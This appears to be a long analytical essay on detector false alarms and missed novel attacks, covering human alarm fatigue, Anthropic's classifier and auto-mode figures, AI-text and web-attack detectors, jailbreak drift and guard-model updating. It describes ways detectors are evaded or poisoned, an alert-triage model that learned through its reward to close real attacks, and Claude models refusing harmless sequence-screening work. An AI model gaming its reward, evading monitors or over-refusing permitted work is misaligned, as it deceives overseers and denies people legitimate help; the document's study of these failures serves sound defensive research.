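Axelsson thought that frequent false alarms would soon lead an operator to ignore every alarm, including the true ones. He had no experiments on intrusion detection to draw on, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills.

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested the idea on 51 volunteers at a university. The volunteers played junior analysts and reviewed 50 alarms about users who had logged in from two distant cities within a short time. They decided which to pass on to a senior analyst. One group saw 25 true and 25 false alarms, and the other saw 7 true and 43 false. Nobody told either group how reliable the alarms were.

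| | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms passed on (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Precision of the alarms passed on (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Correct decisions (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time per alarm (mean) | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The second group did not miss significantly more true alarms, and both groups judged about three quarters of the alarms correctly. The base rate alone can explain most of the second group's lower precision, which Layman and Roden treat as a decline in performance. On average, the first group escalated 78% of the true alarms and, judging from its precision, about a fifth of the false ones. The same rates applied to 7 true and 43 false alarms would give a precision of about 39%, and the second group's mean was 42%.

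The difference in speed is harder to dismiss, and it adds to the time needed to review more alarms. At the second group's pace, reviewing all 10,940 alarms in the worked example would take about 65 hours. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, there would be 1,949 alarms, about half of them true, and reviewing them at the first group's pace would take about eight and a half hours. Professional analysts may well work at a different speed, and real alarms may take longer.

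The experiment lasted less than an hour, which may be too short for people to stop paying attention. Layman and Roden also mention earlier research by Sawyer and Hancock, in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails as these became rarer. The effect appeared when 99% of the emails were harmless.

Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve its actions, and Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these requests. To test how well people catch dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

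These requests were routine questions about an agent's actions, not alarms from a detector that had picked out something suspicious, so people might take a detector's alarms more seriously. The testers also had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment. Anthropic ran the study to support replacing the requests with its own product. Still, a fall from 17% to 5% is what we would expect if people stop reading requests that are almost always harmless.

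### Figures from deployed systems

The figures above for auto mode come from Anthropic, as do those for the guard models that screen for help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the first version of these guard models, which increased refusals on Anthropic's production traffic by 0.38%. Anthropic's announcement of that version called the increase statistically insignificant.

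Cunningham and colleagues later ran a newer version on real queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, from 1 December 2025, as a shadow deployment, which means that it scored the queries without blocking any. A probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a guard model, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, or 500 queries per million. The rate of true and false alarms together is

flag rate = pr + (1 − p)f

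so the false positive rate can be at most 0.05% / (1 − p), or roughly 0.05% if attacks are rare. The flag rate doesn't reveal the precision. Those 500 flags could be nearly all true or nearly all false.

Cunningham and colleagues present this as a large improvement on the earlier 0.38%. But in their own comparison, the previous generation of classifiers had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and two intermediate versions had rates of 0.038% and 0.036%, both lower than the final system's. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from differences in thresholds or traffic. The final system's clearer advantages are that it costs far less to run and testers found fewer ways around it.

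An average over all traffic can also hide a high false positive rate for a small group of users. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder set of science questions. Larger classifiers raised fewer false alarms on these questions while stopping the same share of attacks, so the researchers think the smaller ones weren't capable enough. Cunningham and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they set their probe and the guard models to flag 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the guard models did.

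### Blocked work in biology and security

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows the same contrast on a larger scale. When its classifiers for biology or cybersecurity flag a request, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead, so a user whose request is flagged by mistake usually still gets an answer, but a somewhat worse one. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them.

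Two outside testing firms soon measured how often this happened, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Artificial Analysis saw the weaker model take over on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general benchmark, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The rates in everyday use were probably lower than on these benchmarks.

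Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company expected many false alarms for legitimate biologists. It accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and because the safeguards allowed it to release the model to everyone else. In August, the company rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and updated the training data. The new classifier blocks 85% fewer harmless questions, according to *Fable 5* (2026), a report from the Italian news site Punto Informatico. If the old one blocked 100 of them, the new one would block 15, but we can't calculate a false positive rate without knowing how many harmless questions there were in total. The improvement mainly helps people with everyday questions about health and education. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so the remaining false alarms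 fall mostly on specialists.

A user can set off such a classifier without typing anything suspicious. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a support page for a related model, explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. If a security analyst asks for a summary of a malware report, the report itself might trigger the classifier.

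Users can't complain about a false alarm they don't know about. At launch, Fable 5 notified users when it switched models over biology or cybersecurity, but not when Anthropic's safeguards against rival AI development made its answers less effective. The press article *It blocked us at 'hello'* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that these hidden measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, at least 30% of their requests would be affected. This is not a false positive rate, because some of those requests would be ones Anthropic meant to target.

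False alarms can also hinder safety work. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how well several Claude models screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37.6% of the harmless sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Sonnet and Opus also refused most of the toxins (82.8% and 76.4%). Counting refusals as alarms therefore makes these two models look like better detectors, even though they may not have assessed the sequences they refused.

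Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which alarms are false, which isn't always possible in biology. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* (2026) describes a scientist who wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus, partly to study how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work can have legitimate purposes, and Anthropic could not determine what the researchers it blocked intended. It closed their accounts because they were doing sensitive research and had tried to hide it. A test set would have to label such a request as harmful or harmless, and a detector's measured false positive rate would depend on that label.

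### AI-writing detectors

Detectors of AI-written text are an earlier example of false alarms that fall on one group. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on human-written essays. American eighth-graders wrote 88 of them, and the other 91 came from a Chinese educational forum and were written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The detectors were nearly perfect on the American essays but flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays. Liang's later thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), gives the average false positive rate on the TOEFL essays as 61.22%.

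At that rate, precision is poor even when AI-written essays are fairly common. If 10 students in a group of 100 handed in AI-written essays and the other 90 wrote like the TOEFL candidates, a detector that caught all 10 would also falsely flag about 55 of the others.

Combining several detectors would not have solved the problem. All seven flagged the same 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged about three essays at most. The detectors seem to have shared a shortcut, which the researchers suggest was low perplexity, meaning that a language model can easily predict the words. The 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. People with a limited vocabulary and language models both tend to use common words.

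The two groups of writers differed in age and subject as well as in language, so the comparison alone can't show that word choice caused the false alarms. The researchers therefore used ChatGPT to change the wording. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT rewrote them with a native speaker's vocabulary, and more of the American essays after it simplified their vocabulary. These detectors date from 2023, and newer ones may behave differently.

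The same shortcut also made AI-written text easy to disguise. The researchers had ChatGPT write college admission essays, and the best detector caught all of them. They then asked ChatGPT to revise the essays in more literary language, and no detector caught more than 13% of the revised versions.

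## Why do detectors miss new kinds of attack?

When ChatGPT revised the college essays in more literary language, the essays lost the plain wording that the detectors relied on, and most passed as human. Similarly, a new kind of attack can get past a detector even if the attacker hasn't disguised it, because it may never have had the features that the training attacks shared.

### No output for "unfamiliar"

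A standard two-class detector has no way to report that an input is unlike anything in its training data. Its score p estimates the probability that the input is an attack, and 1 − p is the probability that it is harmless, so the detector divides all the probability between these two classes even when the input resembles neither. A score of 0.5 means that the evidence for the two classes is balanced, which can happen with a very familiar kind of input, so it doesn't show that an input is unfamiliar.

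Suppose, as an invented example, that a web filter has trained on three types of attack, each with its own cue: a script tag, a database command or a shell command. The filter gives every cue a weight of 8 and has a constant of −4, so

score = σ(8 × number of cues − 4)

A request with one cue scores 0.98, and a request with none scores 0.02. An attack of a fourth type that has none of these cues also scores 0.02, the same as a harmless request. This score suggests the request is almost certainly harmless, but it only means that the filter found no sign of the attacks it was trained to detect.

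The new attack might contain a string that has never appeared in a harmless request, but the filter can't use that clue if the string is also missing from its training examples. Training then never changes the string's weight, which stays at its starting value, normally zero. A fine-tuned language model is more complicated because it may already respond to the string as a result of its earlier training on general text. That response could raise or lower the score, and the labelled examples do little to determine which.

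### Holding out a family of web attacks

Kisielewicz and colleagues measured how often this happens, using seven families of attack on websites. One is path traversal, in which an attacker puts strings like "../" into a request to reach files outside the site's public folders. Another, Log4Shell, exploits a flaw made public in December 2021 in logging software. The other five are cross-site scripting, command execution, SQL injection, XML external entities and Shellshock.

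The harmless requests came from the open-appsec project, whose members recorded their own browsing on 692 real websites. The project also supplied the attacks, but its test program sent every payload (the harmful string) in the same bare request. A classifier given only the form of each request, without the payload, could therefore separate attacks from browsing perfectly (AUROC 1.000). To remove this shortcut, the researchers put each payload into a real browsing request, replacing one value such as a search term. The same classifier then did no better than guessing (AUROC 0.496).

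For each family in turn, they followed the same steps:

1. Remove the family from everything except the final test.
2. Train the detector on harmless requests and the other six families.
3. On separate harmless requests and known attacks, rescale the scores into probabilities, giving the two classes equal total weight.
4. Set the threshold so that the detector escalates 5% of those harmless requests to the slow tier.
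5. Test the detector on the family it has never met.

Leaving the family out of steps 3 and 4 matters because an operator facing a truly new attack would have no examples of it to use when adjusting the threshold.

The researchers trained three detectors this way: ModernBERT, the text model with 149 million parameters mentioned earlier; Laya, a model with 421 million parameters built to answer questions with a probability; and a logistic regression on strings of three to five characters. The table shows the share of each held-out family that each detector escalated. ModernBERT's figures are averages over three training runs.

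| Held-out family | ModernBERT | Laya, fine-tuned | Character strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 98% | 94% | 88% |
| Path traversal | 56% | 32% | 3% |
| Command execution | 98% | 97% | 86% |
| SQL injection | 94% | 93% | 68% |
| Log4Shell | 82% | 98% | 36% |
| XML external entities | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Shellshock | 100% | 100% | 91% |

The detectors caught most attacks in most families, but all three did badly on path traversal. These attacks are not especially hard to detect. When traversal was among the training families, ModernBERT escalated 99.8% of the same requests, Laya 99.3% and the character-string model 97.3%. Because the researchers scored the same requests both times, the fall must come from leaving the family out. (Two general-purpose models that the researchers used as they came, without training them on this task, missed far fewer traversal attacks. Their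 undisclosed training data may have included these public attacks, and a later section takes up the comparison.)

ModernBERT often missed attacks with high confidence. Across ten training runs on the traversal task with the same data and settings, it gave 37% to 60% of the traversal attacks a probability below 0.05 of being an attack. With the two classes weighted equally, a score that low means the detector rated the request at least 19 times as likely to be harmless as to be an attack. It escalated between 50% and 81% of the traversal attacks. In some runs, these included attacks that scored below 0.05, because nearly all harmless requests scored so low that the escalation threshold also fell below 0.05.

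All ten runs escalated at least 98.4% of the attacks from known families, so a developer testing on those families could not have known which run would catch 81% of the new attacks and which only 50%. D'Amour and colleagues described this kind of underspecification. The detection rate for Log4Shell varied even more, from 60% to 96% over seven runs. Averaging the probabilities from all the runs didn't solve the problem. The combined detector escalated 75% of the traversal attacks and still gave 38% of them a probability below 0.05.

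A limit of 5% of harmless requests escalated is also loose, as the last section's arithmetic suggests. When the detectors could escalate only 0.1%, the ModernBERT run that had caught 81% of traversal attacks caught 6%, and the character-string model caught none.

These results are a weak basis for predicting how many attacks a detector will miss in the next new family. Only three of the seven families had more than a thousand test attacks, and results varied widely among those three. ModernBERT gave a probability below 0.05 to 56% of traversal attacks but only 3% of cross-site scripting attacks. The study also tested only small detectors, and a much larger model fine-tuned on the same data might miss fewer attacks.

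### Adding a third answer

The researchers also tried a routing rule that can respond to some unfamiliar scores. It compares each request's score with the scores of known attacks and harmless requests. The system closes the request if its score is typical only of harmless requests, raises an alert if the score is typical only of attacks, and escalates the request if the score fits both groups or neither. The rule is statistically guaranteed to close no more than 5% of attacks on average, as long as new attacks come from the same distribution as the known ones.

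With ModernBERT, the rule closed 1.2% of attacks from known families without examination. It also closed 65% of held-out traversal attacks and 43% of held-out Log4Shell attacks, neither of which the guarantee covers. At that traversal rate, a site that receives ten million requests a day, including 10,000 traversal attacks, would leave about 6,500 of those attacks unexamined.

The "neither" outcome helps only if a new attack's score falls in the gap between the two groups. ModernBERT escalated 57% of the held-out cross-site scripting attacks because their scores fell in that gap. Most of the traversal attacks scored among the harmless requests, so the rule did not escalate them.

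Detecting unfamiliar requests therefore requires more than the score. The researchers calculated how far each request's internal representation in ModernBERT lay from those of the training classes, and escalated distant requests as well as high-scoring ones, within the same 5% budget. This raised the share of traversal attacks caught from 81% to 87% in one run and changed the share caught in other attack families by no more than 4 points. The gain is modest, perhaps because a network trained to separate known attacks from harmless requests doesn't have to preserve the features that make other attacks unusual.

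Training without attack examples did not work well either. An anomaly detector that had learned only the usual lengths and characters of harmless values escalated 46% of the traversal attacks, and on every family it caught less than ModernBERT's average. Holding out a family can't hurt such a detector, since it never trains on attacks. But many harmless requests are also unusual, as Sommer and Paxson warned, and they use up the budget.

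### When old and new attacks share a cue

A detector can catch a new kind of attack if the attack shares a feature with those in the training data. That feature may be part of what makes the requests dangerous. It may also be a superficial pattern that happens to appear in the new attacks too, in which case the test result will overstate how well the detector catches new kinds of attack.

Much of the character-string model's apparent ability to detect new attacks came from a shortcut of this kind, recognising the program that prepared them. Websites often receive certain characters in coded form, such as %28 for an opening bracket. The program that supplied the attacks used this form for characters that browsers usually leave unchanged. As a result, %28 appeared in at least 67% of the payloads in four of the families, but in only 0.2% of harmless requests and none of the traversal payloads.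 Decoding all the requests and retraining the model cut the share of held-out cross-site scripting it caught from 88% to 15%, and of command execution from 86% to 14%.

ModernBERT's results hardly changed after decoding, so it must have learned something more general. An older benchmark, from 2007, made both models look better than they were. They caught at least 79% of the attacks in each held-out family, but in four of the six families most attacks contained a run of three or more encoded spaces, which harmless requests almost never did.

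Adding more attacks to the training data can create the same illusion. The researchers added 2,190 exploits for software flaws from 2015 to 2024 to the data used for training and setting thresholds, then tested the detectors on 423 exploits for flaws from 2025 and 2026. With the older exploits added, the character-string model caught 94% of the recent ones, compared with 34% without them. ModernBERT caught 99% with the older exploits added.

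All these exploits came from templates for an automated scanner, so they shared features besides their harmful content, such as random tokens and the addresses of administration pages. To test how much these features mattered, the researchers replaced the attack in 62 exploit requests with a legitimate value, such as a search term or file name, and left the rest unchanged.

| Trained with the older exploits | Recent exploits flagged | Harmless twins flagged |
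|---|---|---|
| Character strings | 94% | 52% |
| ModernBERT | 99% | 89% |
| Classifier that sees no values | 93% | 100% |

Without the older exploits, the character-string model had flagged none of the twins, and ModernBERT had flagged 2%. The last row is the most informative, because that classifier had no access to the attacks. Both detectors had largely learned to recognise a scanner's requests. This would help against attackers who use the same scanner, but it would also cause false alarms on harmless requests of the same shape and might make the detector miss attack requests written by hand.

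### Is it impossible to catch an unseen attack?

Isidoro Román (2026) describes a worse failure and draws a stronger conclusion in *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)*. ML Defender is an open-source system meant to protect hospitals, schools and other small organisations from network attacks. One of its detectors is a set of decision trees that classifies connections using 23 traffic measurements, without reading the traffic's content.

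Isidoro Román trained a detector on CIC-IDS-2017, a public collection of network traffic recorded over several days, with different attacks on each day. The training data came from Tuesday, Thursday and Friday. On examples set aside from those days, the detector had a precision of 0.9945 and a recall of 0.9818. Román used Wednesday's traffic only for the final test. Nearly all the attacks that day were types of denial-of-service attack, which overload a server, that were not in the training data. In this test, precision was 0.987 and recall was 0.024.

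The detector missed nearly 98% of Wednesday's attacks. An operator who watched only the alarms would not have noticed, since almost all of them were correct, partly because attacks made up 36% of the day's connections. More than nine tenths of the attacks came from DoS Hulk, and the detector gave a typical Hulk connection a score of 0.0165. Hulk imitates heavy web traffic, so its measurements overlap with those of harmless connections. Friday's training data included distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many computers overload a server together, but these were evidently not similar enough to help much.

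The paper argues that generalisation was "structurally impossible for any supervised classifier", whatever the algorithm or settings, because the attack types never occur in the training days. Its own results count against this. The first three columns below come from the paper. The false positive rates are calculated from those columns and the numbers of attacks and harmless connections.

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | FPR (calculated) |
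|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.987 | 2.4% | 0.02% |
| 0.50 | 0.951 | 5.5% | 0.16% |
| 0.10 | 0.776 | 20.2% | 3.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.798 | 55.9% | 8.1% |

At the lowest threshold, the detector flagged 55.9% of the new attacks and 8.1% of the harmless connections. A detector that had learned nothing relevant would have flagged about the same share of each. So some of what it learned carried over to the new attacks, but not enough for practical use. No threshold gave this detector both the precision of 0.99 and the recall of 0.95 that the project was aiming for. The experiment tested only one algorithm on one set of measurements, so a different algorithm or different measurements might do better.

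The argument that a detector cannot catch a type of attack left out of its training also conflicts with ModernBERT's results. The model caught an average of at least 94% of attacks across five held-out families of web attack. The results on decoded requests suggest that a quirk of the data does not explain all of this success, and even a little success without the quirk would refute the general claim.

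Training does not guarantee that a detector will give a sensible score to an attack unlike any in its training data. Whether the detector catches it depends on what the attack shares with known attacks, what it shares with harmless traffic, and whether the detector's inputs record the difference. Detectors did badly on path traversal and DoS Hulk, and ModernBERT's ten runs suggest that chance also plays a part.

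### Rules written before the attack

The same weakness affects detection systems whose rules are written and adjusted by hand. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large technology company's computer systems, with about 415,000 logged events a day and 26 types of attack. He tuned the detection rules when only 16 of these types existed, then wrote the other 10 to test how well the system handled attacks it had not been tuned for.

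He tested three versions: the rules alone, one that combines their signals over a graph of linked people, devices and programs, and a complete system in which a language model reviews some of the alerts.

| | Recall, types known when tuning | Recall, types written later | Share of recall lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned rules | 0.85 | 0.22 | 74% |
| Signals combined over a graph | 0.97 | 0.30 | 69% |
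| Complete system | 0.88 (113 of 128) | 0.17 (14 of 81) | 80% |

Canale summarises the loss as two thirds. That is close for the graph method, but the complete system lost about four fifths.

Some of the later attacks may have been harder to detect. Three of the ten types involve copying or reading unusually large amounts of data, and they leave traces in only one log. None of the systems that kept false alarms manageable could find them, because none compared those volumes with normal volumes at the same hour. After noticing this gap, Canale added the comparison, and the system found 29 of 39 such attacks with no extra false alarms. The later attacks, unlike path traversal, were not tested both with and without prior knowledge of them, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from tuning and how much from difficulty. The attacks are also simulated, and the same person wrote both the attacks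 and the rules.

In a further experiment that did involve training on labels, Canale fine-tuned a small language model with 4 billion parameters to review alerts and close the ones it judged harmless. The training data left out the ten later types of attack. After one pass through the data, the model wrongly closed 11% of alerts about familiar attacks and 36% of alerts about new ones. After a second pass, it wrongly closed 2% and 13%, and it still closed 89% of false alarms. Longer training therefore does not always make a detector worse at handling new attacks, although the gap between familiar and new attacks remained.

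Reinforcement learning, in which the model earned a reward for each decision, had the opposite effect. Starting from the model that had made one pass, Canale ran it six times. The resulting models wrongly closed 43% to 86% of the alerts about new attacks, and 14% to 34% of those about familiar ones. He suspects the reward. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing a real attack. For sending an alert to a human reviewer, it earned 0.5 if the alert was a real attack and nothing if it was not. If p is the probability that an alert is a real attack, the average rewards are

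closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p
review: 0.5p

Closing therefore earns a higher expected reward whenever p is below 0.4. A model that gives unfamiliar attacks a low probability will learn to close them, even though a person reviewing them would have caught some. Canale could not test this explanation directly, because the model stated the same confidence in every answer. Raising the penalty for closing a real attack gave mixed results.

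### Detectors that go out of date

Holding out a whole family simulates a sudden change. Attacks also change gradually, so a detector can be accurate at release and slowly get worse. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this for jailbreaks in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*. Their dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from real conversations with chatbots. Many of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where users shared and voted on jailbreaks. The researchers used archived copies of the site to work out how popular each jailbreak was on a given day, and sampled the popular ones more often.

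A detector trained on the first month's data and left unchanged missed a growing share of jailbreaks over the next nine months. The share rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, an increase of more than 25 times. All the jailbreaks in the dataset are of one general kind, texts that people wrote by hand to work with any harmful question, so the dataset leaves out many of the changes that a detector might face. Jailbreaks have also changed considerably since 2023, so these results are better evidence that detectors become less effective over time than of how fast this happens today.

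Malware detectors become outdated in a similar way. Canale trained a classifier on three months of Windows programs from a public collection and tested it on programs from the next eleven months. The monthly share of malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18%. The classifier caught 70% to 96% of this malware, depending on the month, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from known families. AUROC never fell below 0.9986, so a developer who monitored only that measure would have seen little sign of the problem.

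New kinds of harmless data can also lead to missed attacks. Canale trained MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a program, without any harmless programs built with one common set of developer tools. It scored so many of those programs as near-certain malware that any threshold low enough to catch malware also flagged more than 1% of them. With false positives limited to 1%, it would have caught no malware. A model that used features of the file's structure caught about 99% of the malware, so the choice of input made a large difference here.

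### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Regular retraining is the obvious remedy for gradual change. In Canale's malware test, retraining every month kept recall between 96% and 99.5%. But retraining normally needs new labels, which take time and money. Piet and colleagues therefore tried self-training, in which a detector labels its own new data:

1. Train the detector on the first month, using labels checked by people.
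2. Each week, let the current detector label the new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless.
3. Add these prompts to the training data as if the labels were correct.
4. Retrain the detector and use the new version the following week.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, self-training cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. It did as well as weekly retraining on human labels, but needed no human labels after the first month.

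A detector can learn from its own answers by retraining on the prompts it flags. Suppose, as an invented example, that a detector flags any prompt within 1 unit of a jailbreak in its training data, where the distance measures how different two prompts are. Attackers' wording drifts by 0.6 units a week. In the first week, the new jailbreaks are 0.6 units from the original ones, so the detector flags them. By the second week they are 1.2 units away, so an unchanged detector misses them. A detector retrained on the jailbreaks it flagged in the first week still catches the second week's, because they are only 0.6 units from the first week's.

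If someone invents a jailbreak 3 units away from all the others, both detectors miss it. The self-training detector then adds it to the training data labelled as harmless, so the next version may be even more confident that such prompts are harmless. Retraining more often would not help, because the first label is already wrong. Piet and colleagues likewise say that self-training works only when change is gradual, and that it fails on completely new attacks.

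The data may have favoured self-training somewhat. The researchers sampled jailbreaks by popularity, so the same texts probably recur over long periods and give the detector a steady supply of familiar examples. They also assume that attackers do not know about the detector or try to evade it. An attacker who knew that the detector was labelling its own training data could send it many attacks that it narrowly misses, to try to make it worse.

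To find attacks that self-training misses, Piet and colleagues built a second method, active monitoring, which needs no labelled jailbreaks. It separates a suspicious prompt into the possible jailbreak and the harmful question attached to it. It then combines the possible jailbreak with other questions that a chatbot should refuse, sends these new prompts to a language model, and checks whether the answers are harmful. A text that makes the model answer many such questions is a jailbreak, even if its wording is unfamiliar.

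Active monitoring detects jailbreaks by their effects rather than their resemblance to known attacks. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks, while the self-training detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks. But it was better at finding some new types, including strings produced by an automated search. The researchers suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for an analyst, since its false positive rate may be too high for automatic retraining. It also suits jailbreaks better than many other threats, because testing whether an attack works requires a safe copy of the target system.

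### Updating a detector in use

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, updates the guard model that screens its customers' conversations with language models. Sangfor previously updated the guard by hand and could deal with three or four new threats a month. Since April 2026 it has used a partly automated process, with which it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months, or about seven a month. Each update took 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process.

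Unlike the self-training detector, the system does not rely on the guard's own labels to recognise a new threat. People collect new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal tests, research papers and online forums, because the company considers automatic detection of them unreliable. For new subjects, the system calculates how unfamiliar each conversation is:

s(x) = (1/k) Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)))

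φ(x) is a list of numbers representing the meaning of conversation x, and the sum runs over the k = 10 training examples x′ closest to it. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so s(x) is near 0 for a conversation similar to the training examples and larger for one whose subject is further from them.

This score can mark a conversation as unfamiliar, which a two-class detector can't do, but it doesn't distinguish a new threat from a new harmless topic. The system keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples and groups the similar ones. A group with at least 30 members goes to the company's security team, who decide whether it is harmful. Requiring a group keeps the team's workload manageable, but up to 29 similar conversations could pass before anyone looks at them, and an attack used only once might never be found this way.

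Once the team has confirmed a threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new subject, all the harmless examples are matched negatives, which cover the same subject as the harmful ones. If the subject is gambling, the harmful examples ask for help with it and the harmless ones might discourage it. Without the matched negatives, the guard could learn to flag any mention of gambling.

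Ming and colleagues report that when their guard meets an unfamiliar threat, it tends either to pass nearly everything, including harmful requests, or to flag nearly everything, including harmless ones. We would expect this from a detector that has to classify every unfamiliar input as harmful or harmless, so new material can cause false alarms as well as misses. Their system tests the current guard on the new examples and gives more weight in training to whichever kind of request, harmful or harmless, the guard gets wrong.

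Three of the six threats that the paper examines in detail are jailbreak techniques, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese. The other three are subjects that the company had not previously covered, including help with gambling and misinformation about territorial sovereignty. These subjects are new in a different way, because a request about gambling may have been harmless under the old rules and become harmful only when a customer or regulator decided it was. No detector could have inferred that decision from its training data. Piet and colleagues, by contrast, assume that the correct label for a prompt never changes.

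The figures come from the company and its academic partners, and 14 of 15 means that the updated guard met the company's own standard for release. It is harder to judge how well each update works on attacks that the company's language models did not imitate. The gambling examples were variations on at least 30 real or illustrative ones, so they may be less varied than what customers later see. Still, the company now takes about a day to protect its customers after confirming a new threat, down from days or weeks. That doesn't include the time taken to notice the threat, which still depends largely on people.

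## Do human specialists make the same errors?

Experiments show that people make the same two errors as an overfitted detector: they see a familiar threat in harmless cases and overlook new threats. But few of these experiments compare specialists with generalists, and some of the causes they identified don't apply to detectors.

### Trained to see guilt

Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's Guilty!*, tested whether training and experience make investigators better at spotting lies. They showed 44 investigators from Florida and Ontario video of eight suspects, four guilty and four innocent, denying a crime. Forty students watched the same video, half of them after some training in interrogation techniques. The investigators were more confident than the students but no more accurate. Meissner and Kassin concluded that training and experience did not affect how well people told lies from truth,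 but seemed to make them readier to answer "lie". Lowering a detector's threshold similarly makes it raise more alarms without improving its ability to tell threats from legitimate data.

All the liars in those videos were guilty, so the investigators might have been too ready to see either lies or guilt. *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One* (Kassin, Meissner and Norwick, 2005) separated these two biases by using confessions, where believing the speaker means judging him guilty. The researchers recorded prison inmates confessing to their own crimes and to crimes they had not committed. Then 57 investigators and 61 students judged ten confessions, five of them true, on audio or video. In a second experiment, the researchers told 20 other investigators and 21 other students that exactly half of the confessions were true.

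| | True confessions believed (investigators / students) | False confessions believed (investigators / students) |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 69.7% / 70.0% | 60.7% / 41.9% |
| Video | 57.9% / 55.9% | 73.6% / 50.3% |
| Video, told that half were true | 50.0% / 53.3% | 53.0% / 45.7% |

In the first experiment, investigators believed about as many true confessions as students did, but far more false ones. They were evidently biased towards guilt, since a bias towards seeing lies would have made them doubt the confessions. A lower threshold for believing confessions can't fully explain the result, because it would have made them believe more of the true ones too. Investigators were also worse at telling true confessions from false ones, judging 48.3% correctly compared with the students' 58.8%.

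The investigators may have expected most confessions to be true, as they probably are in police work. Once they knew that half were false, they believed about as many confessions as the students did. But they still couldn't tell which ones were true. They were right only 48.5% of the time, no better than guessing, and were still more confident than the students.

Kassin and colleagues suspect that the cues investigators learn to look for lead them astray. A standard police manual recommends watching for signs such as averted eyes, slouching and grooming gestures, but research has not found that these indicate lying. Both groups did better when they could only listen, which fits this explanation. Among the investigators, those with special training believed more false confessions (a correlation of 0.27), and so did those with more years of service (0.37). These correlations are modest and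 can't show that training was the cause. However, in an earlier experiment by Kassin and Fong, people who had just received this kind of training judged denials less accurately, and more confidently, than people without it.

Treating averted eyes as a sign of lying resembles a detector's use of a shortcut, but the investigators learned this useless cue from a manual and instructors. A shortcut predicts the label in the detector's training data, while averted eyes may never have predicted lying anywhere. Better instruction might therefore stop investigators using the cue. Blair (2006), in *From the Field*, found that small changes to a training course can alter people's bias towards judging others deceptive.

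The investigators and students in Kassin and colleagues' study judged the same recordings, so the difficulty of the task doesn't explain why the investigators did worse. The task may have been unusually hard for both groups, because the inmates seemed to be practised liars and had nothing at stake.

### When threats become rare

People can also start raising more false alarms without any training. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 48 students 800 computer-generated faces, one at a time, and asked whether each person was a threat. The faces came from a series of 60 that ran from not very threatening to very threatening, according to other people's ratings. For half the students, 50% of the faces came from the more threatening half of the series throughout. For the rest, that share fell in steps from 50% to 6% after the first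 200 faces.

As threatening faces became rarer, the second group began to call faces threatening that they had earlier judged non-threatening. The first group's judgements did not change. The same shift occurred when 84 students reviewed research proposals and the share of unethical ones fell from a third to about 4%. In a simpler version with blue and purple dots, it occurred even when the researchers told people to be consistent and offered them money for doing so.

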